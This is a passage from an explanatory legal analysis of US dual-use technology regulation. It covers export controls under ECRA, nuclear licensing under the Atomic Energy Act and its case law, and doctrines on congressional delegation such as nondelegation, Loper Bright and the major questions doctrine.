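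The engineer's nationality therefore matters. Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people such as refugees are not foreign persons. For everyone else, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) uses the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer becomes British, BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treats later releases as exports to the United Kingdom, even if he keeps his Indian citizenship. The arms export rules are stricter and count every country where a person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers can read and change, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

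### The is-informed letter

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an *is-informed letter*. ECRA requires the Secretary of Commerce to maintain ways to inform people that they need a licence to export, "either individually by specific notice" or by changing a regulation. ECRA also allows letters about the activities of Americans who may be supporting weapons programmes, and section 4817 allows BIS to use is-informed letters as interim controls on new technologies.

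Such a letter might tell the Ohio company that its small fermenters, which are not on the control list, now need a licence for a particular country because of the risk that a weapons programme will use them. The company must stop those shipments or apply for a licence. A competitor that has received no letter can carry on selling. If BIS refuses every application, the licence requirement has much the same effect as a ban.

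BIS also sends letters that require less. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) lists supplier-list letters, "red flag" letters and Project Guardian requests alongside is-informed letters. A supplier-list letter, for instance, warns a company about a foreign party that is missing from a public BIS list. Recipients of these warnings generally have to look into the customer and resolve any concerns, whereas an is-informed letter directly requires the recipient to get a licence.

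The main argument for is-informed letters is speed. EPA may take six years to get from its first screening of a chemical to a final rule, and a foreign buyer who knew an export rule was coming could stock up before it took effect. In 2022, BIS sent letters to chip companies before publishing its 7 October rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer it quotes saw "more and more" use of the letters to get ahead of formal rules on emerging technologies.

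A general rule also treats competitors alike and tells the public what the government has decided, while a letter to one company may do neither. The provision that authorises the letters does not require a separate finding. Officials must instead justify a letter under the policy tests in section 4811, and outsiders who have not seen the letter cannot check whether they did. These objections are stronger when a letter stands in for a rule for years than when BIS soon follows it with a published rule.

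BIS has extended this method to a different area of law, the rules meant to keep certain Chinese and Russian technology out of American cars. Under eCFR's *§ 791.311 "Is-informed" notices*, it may send these notices to car manufacturers and importers of hardware for connected vehicles.

### Two neighbouring statutes

ECRA covers most sensitive civilian goods. Two older laws cover weapons and national emergencies, and a different fact triggers each law's powers.

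| Statute | Trigger | Main department |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | An item under US jurisdiction is to go to a foreign country or person, and a control would serve the policy in section 4811 | Commerce |
| Arms Export Control Act (1976) | The item or service is on the US Munitions List | State |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad | Treasury, for most sanctions |

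Under the *Arms Export Control Act*, the President designates "defense articles" and "defense services", which make up the Munitions List. Exporting anything on the list generally requires a licence from the State Department, even when the buyer is friendly. A fighter jet's radar clearly belongs on the list. A fermenter normally falls under ECRA because its ordinary use is civilian, but ECRA does not limit the power to move an item onto the Munitions List.

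To use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, the President must first declare a national emergency. The Act can apply to money and property as well as goods, and the Treasury uses it to freeze the assets of foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it does not authorize the President to impose tariffs.

This emergency law was once the legal basis for the whole dual-use export control system. When the Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001, President Bush declared an emergency and used the emergency powers to keep the act's rules in force. Presidents renewed the declaration every year. BIS's *Federal Register Notices 2017* (2017) records the agency updating its statement of legal authority to cite that year's renewal. ECRA ended this arrangement in 2018 by giving most of the rules a permanent statute.

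ECRA kept one limit from the emergency law. BIS generally may not use ECRA to control what that law protects, including personal communications and informational materials such as books and films.

### What the security ground does not reach at home

The Ohio company can sell its fermenter to a brewery in Texas without asking BIS, because the sale involves no export, no foreign person and no foreign adversary. ECRA's rules on an "in-country transfer" don't apply either, because the U.S. Code defines the term as a change of user or use "within the same foreign country". If the tank bursts and injures a worker, the case falls under the health-and-safety ground.

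If an American company developed a civilian tool that made it much easier to attack hospitals and sold it only to American citizens inside the United States, ECRA would not let BIS require a license for those sales merely because the tool was dangerous. ECRA's policy statement mentions terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, but it describes the law's purpose and does not itself grant powers. The powers Congress granted cover exports, foreign transfers and a few specific activities.

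Some national-security rules also apply to domestic activity. A domestic buyer breaks the law by buying or storing an item knowing that someone is about to export it illegally. BIS's connected-car rules limit what manufacturers can sell to American drivers because some parts come from foreign adversaries.

The provision on weapons activities is less clear. It applies to Americans "wherever located" who may be supporting the development of chemical or biological weapons, and part of it does not mention a foreign programme. Read literally, it could cover an American working alone in the United States. After *Bond*, in which the Supreme Court refused to apply a chemical weapons law to an ordinary local poisoning, a court might well want clearer wording before accepting that reading. Either way, the provision deals with weapons and would not let BIS require licences for ordinary domestic sales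 of fermenters.

Congress can regulate private business within the United States on national-security grounds. It did so for nuclear materials in the Atomic Energy Act, and the Defense Production Act gives the President certain powers over domestic industry. But a regulator has to rely on one of those statutes, because the phrase "national security" in an export law does not grant the same powers.

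### Is economic leadership a matter of security?

Critics object that "security" in these laws now includes the ordinary aim of staying ahead in business. Export controls began mainly as a way to keep weapons out of the wrong hands, but Cremean describes ECRA as placing both economic and military considerations under "the national security umbrella". If losing a commercial lead is a threat to security, then so is almost any successful foreign competitor, and the national-security ground excludes very little. ECRA requires BIS to refuse a licence when an export would do enough harm to American defence suppliers, whereas a health department could not refuse a laboratory's licence to please a rival drug company.

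Defenders of the broader view reply that armies now depend on technology that commercial companies develop. Cremean gives the example of SpaceX, which sent 5,000 terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service to Ukraine when Russia invaded in 2022. The Ukrainians used this civilian product in combat, and the American government later contracted for a version called Starshield to keep wartime communications going. On this view, a country that loses its lead in satellites or chips will have a weaker army some years later, so it would be foolish to wait until the technology is in a weapon before acting.

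The current administration takes the same position. The White House (2026) strategy on science and technology, published in August, links leadership in those fields to military dominance and warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American technology. MeriTalk reported that its priorities for battlefield advantage include AI, semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. Because the government that issued the strategy also uses the export powers, the document is better evidence of how officials think than of whether they are right.

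The reply is convincing for technologies with a clear path to military use, but it does not show that every American lead is a security interest. ECRA does not fully support that claim either. The leadership test can weigh against a control, because companies that lose foreign customers have less money for research. Fergusson and Kerr (2021) note in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that Congress and the executive branch have struggled for decades to balance security with competitiveness.

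Congress also tied the most openly economic reason for refusing a licence to the government's security needs. BIS can count lost American jobs as harm to the defence industrial base only if the workers' skills are necessary for continued US production of an item that the Defense Department or another federal agency is likely to acquire to advance national security.

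## The Atomic Energy Act, which rests on both grounds

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, a company needs a federal licence to build, run or export a nuclear reactor, and the regulator may refuse one on safety or security grounds. Congress first gave reactor licensing to the Atomic Energy Commission, which it abolished in 1974, and then to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Export Control Reform Act, by contrast, lets officials block the export of a fermenter but gives them almost no say over its sale within the United States.

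### From government monopoly to private licences

Congress first legislated on atomic energy in 1946, the year after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all "fissionable material" in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and provided compensation for previous owners. The Commission also owned every plant that produced the material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

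The 1946 Act provided for private licences to use atomic energy, but on terms that made them nearly useless for generating electricity. The Commission first had to report to the President on each practical use, and Congress then had 90 days in session to consider the report. Except for research, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A reactor fuelled with ordinary uranium always makes some plutonium, so this clause alone kept private companies out of most nuclear power.

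The 1946 Act treated the two grounds unequally. The Commission had to refuse a licence if it would be "inimical" (harmful) "to the common defense and security". For health, the Act required only that a licensee be equipped to follow the Commission's safety standards. But health was also part of the case for the monopoly. The Senate's report on the bill said that making fissionable material carried serious hazards to public health, and that minimising them was "clearly a governmental function". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, quoted the report in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987).

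By 1954 Congress had concluded that the Commission lacked the resources to develop power reactors as fast as the technology allowed, so it rewrote the Act to let private companies own and run them.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of plutonium and enriched uranium | The government | The government until 1964, then private owners too |
| Private power reactors | Barred in practice | Allowed with a licence |
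| Harm that requires the Commission to refuse a licence | To the common defence and security | To the common defence and security, or to public health and safety |

In 1964 Congress dropped its finding that the government must hold title to all *special nuclear material*, the newer term for plutonium and enriched uranium. It added, as the U.S. Code records, that private ownership did not reduce the Commission's authority to regulate the material for either public safety or national security. Government ownership had been the main security control, because the government could refuse to hand over its plutonium. Once companies owned the material, the Commission needed a legal ground for any refusal.

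### Findings, purposes and the licensing test

The Act opens by describing atomic energy as a dual-use technology, "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". Congress then declared that atomic energy should contribute as much as possible to the general welfare, subject always to the "paramount objective" of the common defence and security. This declaration (42 U.S.C. 2011) does not mention health.

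In the Act's findings (section 2012), Congress gave both public health and safety and national security as reasons for regulating nuclear materials and facilities. Congress also found that atomic energy is vital to the common defence and security for "all other purposes" as well as military ones. On that finding, even a civilian power station is a security interest. The Act's purposes (section 2013) include government control of nuclear material, whoever owns it, and wide participation in peaceful uses as far as both grounds allow, so the Act promotes the industry as well as restraining it.

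Under the Act's licensing sections, the Commission may not issue a licence if, "in the opinion of the Commission", issuing it would be inimical to the common defence and security "or to the health and safety of the public". Because of the word "or", failing on either ground is enough to bar a licence, however strong the applicant is on the other. A utility with a sound reactor, for example, could still be refused on security grounds if it had no reliable way to track its enriched uranium.

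Some of the Commission's other powers rest on only one ground. Under section 161 of the Act, it may make rules to guard against the loss or diversion of special nuclear material and to prevent uses that would harm the common defence. It may also regulate "the design, location, and operation of facilities" to protect health, life and property, and that clause does not mention defence.

Congress defined the security ground in section 11 of the Act, but only by saying that "common defense and security" means "the common defense and security of the United States". This establishes whose security counts, but leaves unclear whether the phrase covers economic strength, the confidence of allies or a foreign air raid on a power station. Congress did not define "the health and safety of the public" at all, so it left open which public it meant. The Commission and the courts had to work out what both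 phrases meant case by case.

### Siegel and the threat from Cuba

Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, on unpopulated land about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to join the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. He argued that the Commission should consider the danger over the reactors' expected working life, from 1970 to 2011, and not only the state of the world in 1967.

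The hearing board let Siegel intervene and then asked the Commission whether to consider enemy action. The Commission told the board not to, citing a rule it had just proposed on the subject. The board therefore stopped Siegel from cross-examining witnesses about an attack, and it approved the permits.

In *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act's public safety or national security grounds required an applicant to show that its plant could withstand an attack. There is a decent argument that both did, since a bombed reactor could harm people nearby as badly as one that failed by itself, and losing a large power station to an enemy sounds like a matter of defence.

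The Commission read both phrases more narrowly. It took the common defence and security to cover four matters:

- safeguarding special nuclear material
- keeping applicants free of foreign control
- protecting Restricted Data, the Act's term for secret information about nuclear weapons and materials
- making sure the military had enough nuclear material

It took health and safety to cover the applicant's competence and the plant's protection against accidents.

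The Commission also had practical reasons. Nobody could predict what weapons an enemy would use decades later, and no civilian plant could withstand the full range of modern weapons. The country relied on its armed forces to deal with such attacks, and everyone shared the risk. Much of the relevant information was secret, so a public hearing was a poor place to discuss it.

The court accepted the Commission's reading. It found that Congress included the security phrase because it worried that industry would use up material the military needed, that private holders would lose material or let it be diverted, and that disloyal people would get hold of material or secrets. The health phrase, it found, was about industrial accidents. An applicant had to prove that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not that it was "invulnerable" to a foreign enemy.

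An Act that rests on both grounds can still leave a danger unregulated. The court allowed the Commission to ignore the risk of enemy attack but did not require it to, and stressed how much Congress had left to the agency's judgement. The Commission's rule is still in the regulations as 10 CFR 50.13.

Congress no longer leaves protection against sabotage by small groups entirely to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2005 it ordered the NRC to write a rule on the *design basis threat*, the kind of attack a plant's own guards and barriers must be able to defeat.

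### Adequate protection and its cost

Section 182 of the Act contains a second formula for the health-and-safety ground. It requires an applicant to give the Commission enough information to find that its use of nuclear material will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". In a dispute over old reactors, the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether cost could affect what counts as adequate.

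The NRC can order the owner of an existing plant to adopt new safety improvements, and it calls such an order a *backfit*. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission complained that the first backfit rule, from 1970, had not made the NRC look systematically at the need to improve older plants. In 1985 the chairman of the NRC's reform task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe.

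The NRC adopted a new rule that year, under which it would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased protection and the benefit justified the cost. The rule exempted changes needed to ensure "no undue risk", the NRC's other name for adequate protection. But the NRC said cost would still count whenever it considered giving "no undue risk" a new and stricter meaning. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued and argued that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost when deciding whether to order a backfit.

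In 1987 the D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. It read the Act as having two levels:

1. *Adequate protection* is compulsory. The NRC must decide what it requires, and impose it on every plant, without regard to cost. An owner's "pleas of poverty" make no difference.
2. *Extra protection* is optional. Section 161 lets the NRC demand more than adequate protection, and in deciding whether to do so it may weigh costs against benefits as strictly as it likes.

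The court struck the rule down because it allowed the Commission to consider cost at the first, compulsory level. Section 182 does not mention cost, and Congress knew how to ask for a comparison of costs and benefits, as it had for flood control in 1936. The Commission itself had written in 1973 that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". Judge Williams joined only the court's account of the optional level. He saw no reason to rule on the compulsory one because the two sides did not disagree about it.

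The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to state that cost is not a factor in ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in 1989, according to Environmental Law Reporter.

Adequate protection does not require zero risk. The 1987 opinion quotes the benzene case on that point, but the Atomic Energy Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act put the burden of uncertainty on different parties. OSHA had to show a significant risk before it could tighten a limit for factories already running. A reactor's owner cannot start it until the Commission makes the safety finding, so a lack of evidence delays the owner. In 1961, the Supreme Court noted that a company that had begun building before the Commission's final safety finding did so at its own risk and might never get an operating licence.

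The ban on considering cost is weaker than it looks, because the NRC also decides what "adequate" means. A regulator concerned about cost could choose a lower level of protection without citing cost as the reason. The court conceded that "adequate protection" is not "self-defining", and it set no numerical standard.

The 1987 decision was about health and safety, and the court did not discuss cost under the security ground. In staff guidance, the NRC has nonetheless described the decision as a ruling on adequate protection for health and safety "or the common defense and security". On that view, an owner cannot avoid a basic security measure by saying it cannot afford it either.

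### A reactor for the Philippines

In November 1976 Westinghouse applied for a licence to export a reactor to the Philippines. The plant would stand at Napot Point on Luzon, in an earthquake zone and near four volcanoes. It would also be about 12 miles from the American naval base at Subic Bay and 40 miles from Clark Air Force Base. About 32,000 American service members were in the area.

An export licence must pass the same "inimical" test as a domestic one. In 1978 Congress added detailed conditions meant to stop buyers from turning civilian technology into weapons. It also let the President authorise an export that the NRC had not approved, though Congress could vote to disapprove it.

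A divided NRC approved the reactor's export in May 1980. It looked only at effects on American territory and on the "global commons", areas such as the oceans that belong to no country. It judged that even a core meltdown would have an "extremely small" effect on either. The NRC held that it had no jurisdiction over effects on people in the Philippines. It thought it could consider effects on the American bases there, but chose not to.

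Environmental groups argued that this made the finding meaningless. Part of their case was that a serious accident at Napot Point would harm national security as well as public safety, because it would endanger American forces and shake the confidence of allies. Commissioner Bradford, who voted against the licence, reasoned similarly. The government replied that "common defense and security" in export cases refers to the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the NRC could rely on the President's departments to judge anything else.

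The D.C. Circuit upheld the licence in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981), but the two judges who took part, from a panel of three, disagreed on why. Judge Wilkey thought that an export that met the weapons conditions would normally satisfy the security ground too, unless there were "unusual circumstances". He did not think bases abroad or earthquakes counted as such circumstances.

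On the health ground, Judge Wilkey read "the public" as the American public inside the United States. The Act's definition limits only the security ground to the United States, so he relied instead on the presumption that Congress does not regulate inside other countries unless it clearly says so. He also worried about overriding the Philippines' own nuclear regulator. He added that if American licences became too hard to get, buyers would turn to less careful suppliers, and fewer reactors would come with American safety features and checks against weapons use.

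Judge Robinson was troubled that the NRC had approved the reactor with "virtually no technical review" of its dangers. He voted to uphold the licence only because the statute was unclear and he thought the court had to defer to the agency's reading of it. Environmental Law Reporter described the two judges' reasons as fundamentally different and sometimes contradictory.

The decision is a weak precedent. It let the NRC ignore harm to people abroad, but only one judge held that this was the better reading of the Act, and even he thought the NRC could choose to consider such harm. The Supreme Court abandoned the kind of deference Judge Robinson gave the agency in 2024, so a court facing the question today would have to interpret the Act for itself.

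### States can enforce safety but not security

The choice of ground also determines who enforces a nuclear rule. Since 1959, section 274 of the Act has allowed the federal regulator, by agreement with a state's governor, to give the state the job of protecting the public from many kinds of radioactive material. Most states have now signed such agreements and are called *Agreement States*. The NRC keeps control of reactors and exports in every state.

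An agreement with a state under Section 274 does not affect the NRC's authority to protect the common defence and security or to guard against the loss or diversion of special nuclear material.

When a hospital in an Agreement State treats cancer with a machine that contains radioactive cobalt, state officials license and inspect the machine and can penalise the hospital for leaving it unguarded. The NRC has given up its ordinary safety powers over the hospital, so it can give the hospital a direct order only on national security grounds.

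### Radioactive materials after 2001

That division became important after the attacks of September 2001. Hospitals, universities and factories hold radioactive sources that cannot make a nuclear explosion but could contaminate a city block if terrorists packed them around ordinary explosives. Either public safety or national security could justify requiring locks and guards for these sources, as with plague bacteria.

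After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC first relied on its authority to protect the common defence and security. According to an NRC order of August 2013, the agency used that authority to issue "immediately effective" orders to its own licensees and to those of Agreement States. This was quick and let one agency set the same requirements in every state. It also put the federal regulator in charge of security at sites that state officials already licensed for safety.

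In 2005 NRC staff and the Agreement States worked out a different approach for a larger group of licensees. The NRC would base the next set of controls on public health and safety, so that the states could issue and enforce them. In *Comments from Commissioner Merrifield on COMSECY-05-0028*, Merrifield voted for the staff's proposal, "Initiatives for Increasing Agreement State Participation in the Control of Sources", and praised the staff and the states for working it out so quickly. He wrote that he had strongly supported using the security authority for the orders after 2001, and still did.

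The NRC published the new order, known as Increased Controls, on 1 December 2005. The Federal Register notice first cites the "health and safety hazards posed by the uncontrolled material" and then theft by people who mean harm. According to an NRC press release, the Agreement States had issued the controls to their own licensees by the next day, and about 2,200 licensees nationwide had received them. The NRC's *Security Orders and Requirements* confirms that the agency used its health-and-safety authority for this order and its security authority for several others.

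The NRC still relied on its authority over the common defence, "which has not been relinquished to the Agreement States", when it ordered extra precautions in March 2006 for shipping large quantities of radioactive material. A company in an Agreement State could therefore answer to the state for how it stored a source and to the NRC for how it shipped the same source.

In December 2007 the NRC ordered nearly 1,000 of its own licensees to fingerprint and run criminal history checks on anyone with unescorted access to the most dangerous radioactive sources. Congress had required this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. EPOnline's *NRC Orders Criminal History Checks to Access Radioactive Material* (2007) reported that the agency planned to follow the order with a rule.

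The NRC published that rule, 10 CFR Part 37, in March 2013. It applies to radioactive sources in Categories 1 and 2, the two most dangerous international categories. Licensees must do background checks on staff, keep the material in zones where they can detect an intruder, plan with the local police and protect shipments. The NRC gave its own licensees a year to comply and the Agreement States three years to adopt matching rules.

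In the meantime, the NRC kept issuing orders on the security ground, basing its October 2013 *Order Imposing Additional Security Measures* on the common defence. Agreement States now enforce their own versions of Part 37, which they can do only because the same precautions also protect public health and safety.

In 2005 the NRC chose its legal ground largely according to who it wanted to enforce the rules, not according to the danger, which was much the same in each case. The safety reasoning was still real, because a stolen source can burn or kill whoever handles it, whether a terrorist or a scrap dealer took it. This weakens the objection that officials simply pick whichever statutory ground is convenient. Congress relied on the same overlap between safety and security when it put background checks into the pathogen law.

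The NRC could not have made the same choice for every nuclear risk. A state health department would have little basis for stopping a sale of plutonium to a foreign weapons programme, because the sale might not injure anyone in that state.

### Launch licences and the British nuclear regulator

The American law on commercial space launches lists both grounds together. Under 51 U.S.C. 50905, the Secretary of Transportation issues licences consistent with public health and safety, the safety of property, and the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States, none of which Congress called paramount.

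The Federal Aviation Administration, which handles launch applications, estimates the danger to people on the ground if a rocket breaks up in flight. The Transportation Department must also consult the Defense Department on national security and the State Department on foreign policy. The government can therefore block the launch of a safe rocket because of the satellite it carries. Even when the satellite needs no licence of its own, the Secretary of Transportation may prevent a launch that would jeopardise safety, national security or foreign policy interests.

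By contrast, Britain's Energy Act 2013 set up the Office for Nuclear Regulation as a statutory body with five separate purposes: nuclear safety, health and safety on nuclear sites, nuclear security, nuclear safeguards and transport. *Safeguards* are checks that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

Parliament defined each purpose in its own section. Nuclear safety means protecting people from the harm that radiation from nuclear sites could cause. Nuclear security covers the security of civil nuclear sites, the material on them or in transit, and sensitive nuclear information. An operator can learn much more from these definitions than from the American one, which defines "common defense and security" by repeating the phrase.

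Separate definitions can create disputes about whether a rule serves safety or security. These disputes matter less in Britain because the Office for Nuclear Regulation enforces both. If an inspector finds a broken lock on a store of nuclear material, the Office can act whether the lock was meant to contain radiation or prevent theft.

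## Why these statutes are written broadly, and what limits them

Congress usually leaves the key terms of these statutes open, unlike the British Parliament in its nuclear law. An official must decide what "unreasonable risk", "adequate protection" or "significant contribution to the military potential" means for a particular chemical, reactor or machine tool. Giving officials this power is called *delegation*, and Congress delegates more when it uses broader words.

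### Five reasons for broad wording

The usual explanation is that technology changes faster than law. If Congress had named every dangerous microbe in the pathogen law, it would have needed a new act for each addition. Instead, it wrote a test for listing microbes and left the list to the health secretary. Narrow wording can also leave a gap that takes years to close, as the wording of EPA's accident power did for attacks on chemical plants. But this argument supports a flexible list more than a vague test. The pathogen law combines a list that officials can change with fairly exact criteria for changing it.

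Lawmakers also rely on the expertise of agency staff, such as toxicologists and reactor engineers. That expertise is a good reason to let agencies find facts but a weaker reason to let them settle questions of value, and a vague statute lets them do both. Experts can estimate how many workers will get leukaemia at a given level of benzene, but they cannot work out from their training how many cases are acceptable.

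Secrecy matters mostly in national security regulation. Officials may know from an intercepted message that a company supplies a missile programme, but be unable to publish the message. This justifies keeping the evidence secret, but it does not require a vague law. BIS publishes the test for adding a company to its Entity List and can still keep its intelligence on that company secret.

The other two reasons are political. A member of Congress who votes for "safe" workplaces can take credit for the goal and later blame the agency for the cost. Vague words also help assemble a majority, because members who disagree can vote for the same phrase. Justice Rehnquist thought both had happened in the workplace law behind the benzene case. He cast the fifth vote against the benzene rule because he believed Congress had unconstitutionally left the hardest choice, between lives and money, to the Labor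 Department. He called the requirement that limits be "feasible" a "legislative mirage" that members could interpret as they liked. Still, without a vague compromise, Congress may pass no law at all.

### When Congress hands over more power

*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) presents a theory of these choices that treats Congress much like a company deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. In a review, Carpenter (2004) called this trade-off between delegating internally and externally the book's central achievement.

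In their model, the typical member of Congress can let a committee write the details of a policy or leave them to the executive branch. Both know more about the subject than she does, and both have aims of their own. If she chooses the executive, she can attach procedures that limit its discretion. She picks whichever route will probably produce a policy closest to what she wants. The model gives three predictions:

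- Congress gives the executive less discretion under *divided government*, when one party holds the presidency and another controls at least one house of Congress.
- It gives more discretion on subjects that are uncertain or need a lot of information.
- It gives more discretion when the relevant committee's views are far from those of the whole chamber, because other members then trust the committee's drafts less.

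Epstein and O'Halloran tested the theory on major federal laws passed after the Second World War, measuring how much authority each law gave the executive and how tightly it constrained that authority. Their main finding was that Congress delegates less under divided government. They also examined whether individual members vote for delegation more often when the president belongs to their own party. Postell (2023), summarising the wider literature, adds that a divided government tends to give narrow powers to officers whom the president cannot easily control.

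The statutes on dual-use technology fit this theory only in part. Congress passed the emergency powers act in 1977 and ECRA in 2018, each time with one party holding the presidency and both houses, and both acts give the executive wide discretion. In 2016 a Republican Congress rewrote the chemicals law under a Democratic president, adding many deadlines and required findings. But a Democratic Congress passed the very broad workplace safety law of 1970 under a Republican president. Four laws are too few to prove much either way.

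The theory's evidence also comes mainly from a period when the two parties overlapped more than they do now. Farhang (2021) argues that party polarisation complicates the link between Congress and the power of agencies. The prediction about uncertainty is probably more useful here, since officials who control new weapons-related technology face a great deal of uncertainty whichever party is in charge.

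### The case for narrow drafting

A narrow law lets companies know in advance what is restricted. The Ohio company that makes fermenters can check the control list before it signs a contract, but it cannot know at that point whether BIS will later send a letter restricting the sale.

Narrow drafting also makes it easier for voters to hold someone responsible, because Congress sets the limit itself. When a statute asks for "appropriate" limits, members of Congress and officials can blame each other.

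Vague powers are also easier to abuse, or at least to use erratically. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts noted that President Trump raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% less than a week after imposing it, and to 125% the next day. Congress may struggle to take such a power back, because ending a national emergency against the President's wishes requires enough votes to override a veto. Dozens of emergencies under the 1977 act remain in force, including the first, declared more than four decades ago during the Iranian hostage crisis.

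Justice Gorsuch also argued in the same case that laws tend to last when they need broad support in Congress, so people can plan around them. An official can change a rule made under a vague law much more quickly.

Congress can give officials a broad purpose and still limit the actions they take to pursue it. One tariff law caps a temporary surcharge at 15% and 150 days. Expiry dates make Congress reconsider a programme, but the programme can lapse if Congress doesn't renew it, as the chemical security programme did in 2023.

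### The intelligible principle

The Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and under the *nondelegation doctrine* Congress may not hand those powers to anyone else. In practice, courts allow a delegation if Congress supplies an *intelligible principle*, a standard that tells the official what goal to pursue and what limits apply. The phrase comes from a 1928 case about a law that let the President adjust tariffs to equalise American and foreign production costs.

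The test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. One of those laws let the President ban certain shipments of oil without specifying when he should do so. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) describes the doctrine as "remarkably lax".

That comment concerns the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the main recent attempt to revive the doctrine. The FCC, the federal telephone regulator, makes phone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. An advocacy group argued that this was a tax with no upper limit. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Kagan reasoned that Congress had told the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for the programme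 and no more, and had described the services and people it should support.

The group also objected that a private company helps calculate the charge. Kagan answered that the FCC "is in control" because it reviews and adopts the figures, SCOTUSblog reports. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*, he took some comfort that the Court left two provisions, on "additional" and "advanced" services, open to a later challenge.

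Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, concluded that the Court was losing interest in a stricter test, probably because it had found other ways to restrain agencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, correctly replies that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down another delegation, but "adequate protection" and the policy tests in ECRA give officials at least as much guidance as many standards the Court has accepted.

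The nondelegation doctrine has more effect as a reason to read laws narrowly than as a ground for striking them down. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens warned that OSHA's interpretation of the Occupational Safety and Health Act would give the agency such sweeping power that the Act might be unconstitutional, so he chose a reading that required OSHA to find a significant risk before regulating.

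### Who decides what a vague word means

For 40 years, the courts helped agencies use vague statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), a judge who found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

The dispute was over a fisheries law that let the government require boats to carry observers, who check the catch. The law was unclear about who should pay the observers, and officials made some herring boat owners pay. Lower courts had accepted the officials' reading under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. They may give weight to an agency's experience, but they cannot accept its reading merely because the statute is ambiguous.

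Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give officials discretion. The Court recognised that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" may give an agency discretion, and that a judge should then decide its limits. In reactor licensing, for example, a court decides whether the NRC may consider cost when it defines adequate protection, while the NRC decides how thick a containment wall should be.

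The decision's effect on export controls is less certain because it rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from that Act's review provisions.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. Justice Barrett explained the doctrine in 2023 with the example of a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and asks her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. The trip fits the literal request, but most parents would expect her to ask first.

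The U.S. Supreme Court opinions in the tariff case discuss most of the earlier examples. The government lost every dispute in this table except the one over health workers.

| Case | Words in the law | What the government wanted to do |
|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "drugs", including articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | Regulate cigarettes |
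| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halt evictions during the pandemic |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people |
| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | A general power to set safety requirements for health care facilities | Require vaccination for millions of health workers |
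| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Move the country's power plants away from coal |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student aid rules | Cancel $430 billion of student debt |

The Supreme Court decided the two vaccine cases on the same day, and both concerned safety. In the first, OSHA had never adopted a broad public health rule of that kind. In the second, the government already required health workers to take various precautions, and state vaccination rules for them were common. An unfamiliar use of an old power is therefore much more vulnerable in court than a familiar one, even when both rest on the same statutory ground.

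Judges are suspicious of an agency's claim of authority when the agency has found a new power in an old law, changed its interpretation of the law, or moved into a subject outside its expertise. They are also suspicious when the agency relies on an obscure clause or on a word so general that it could cover almost anything.

### The tariff ruling

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* was the first case in which any justices applied the doctrine to a law about foreign threats. The six justices who rejected the tariffs all relied on the ordinary meaning of the emergency powers act, which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

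The government could not name any other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax. Justice Kagan counted 99 actions that the clause allows by combining its nine verbs with its 11 objects, and none of the 98 besides the disputed one raises revenue.

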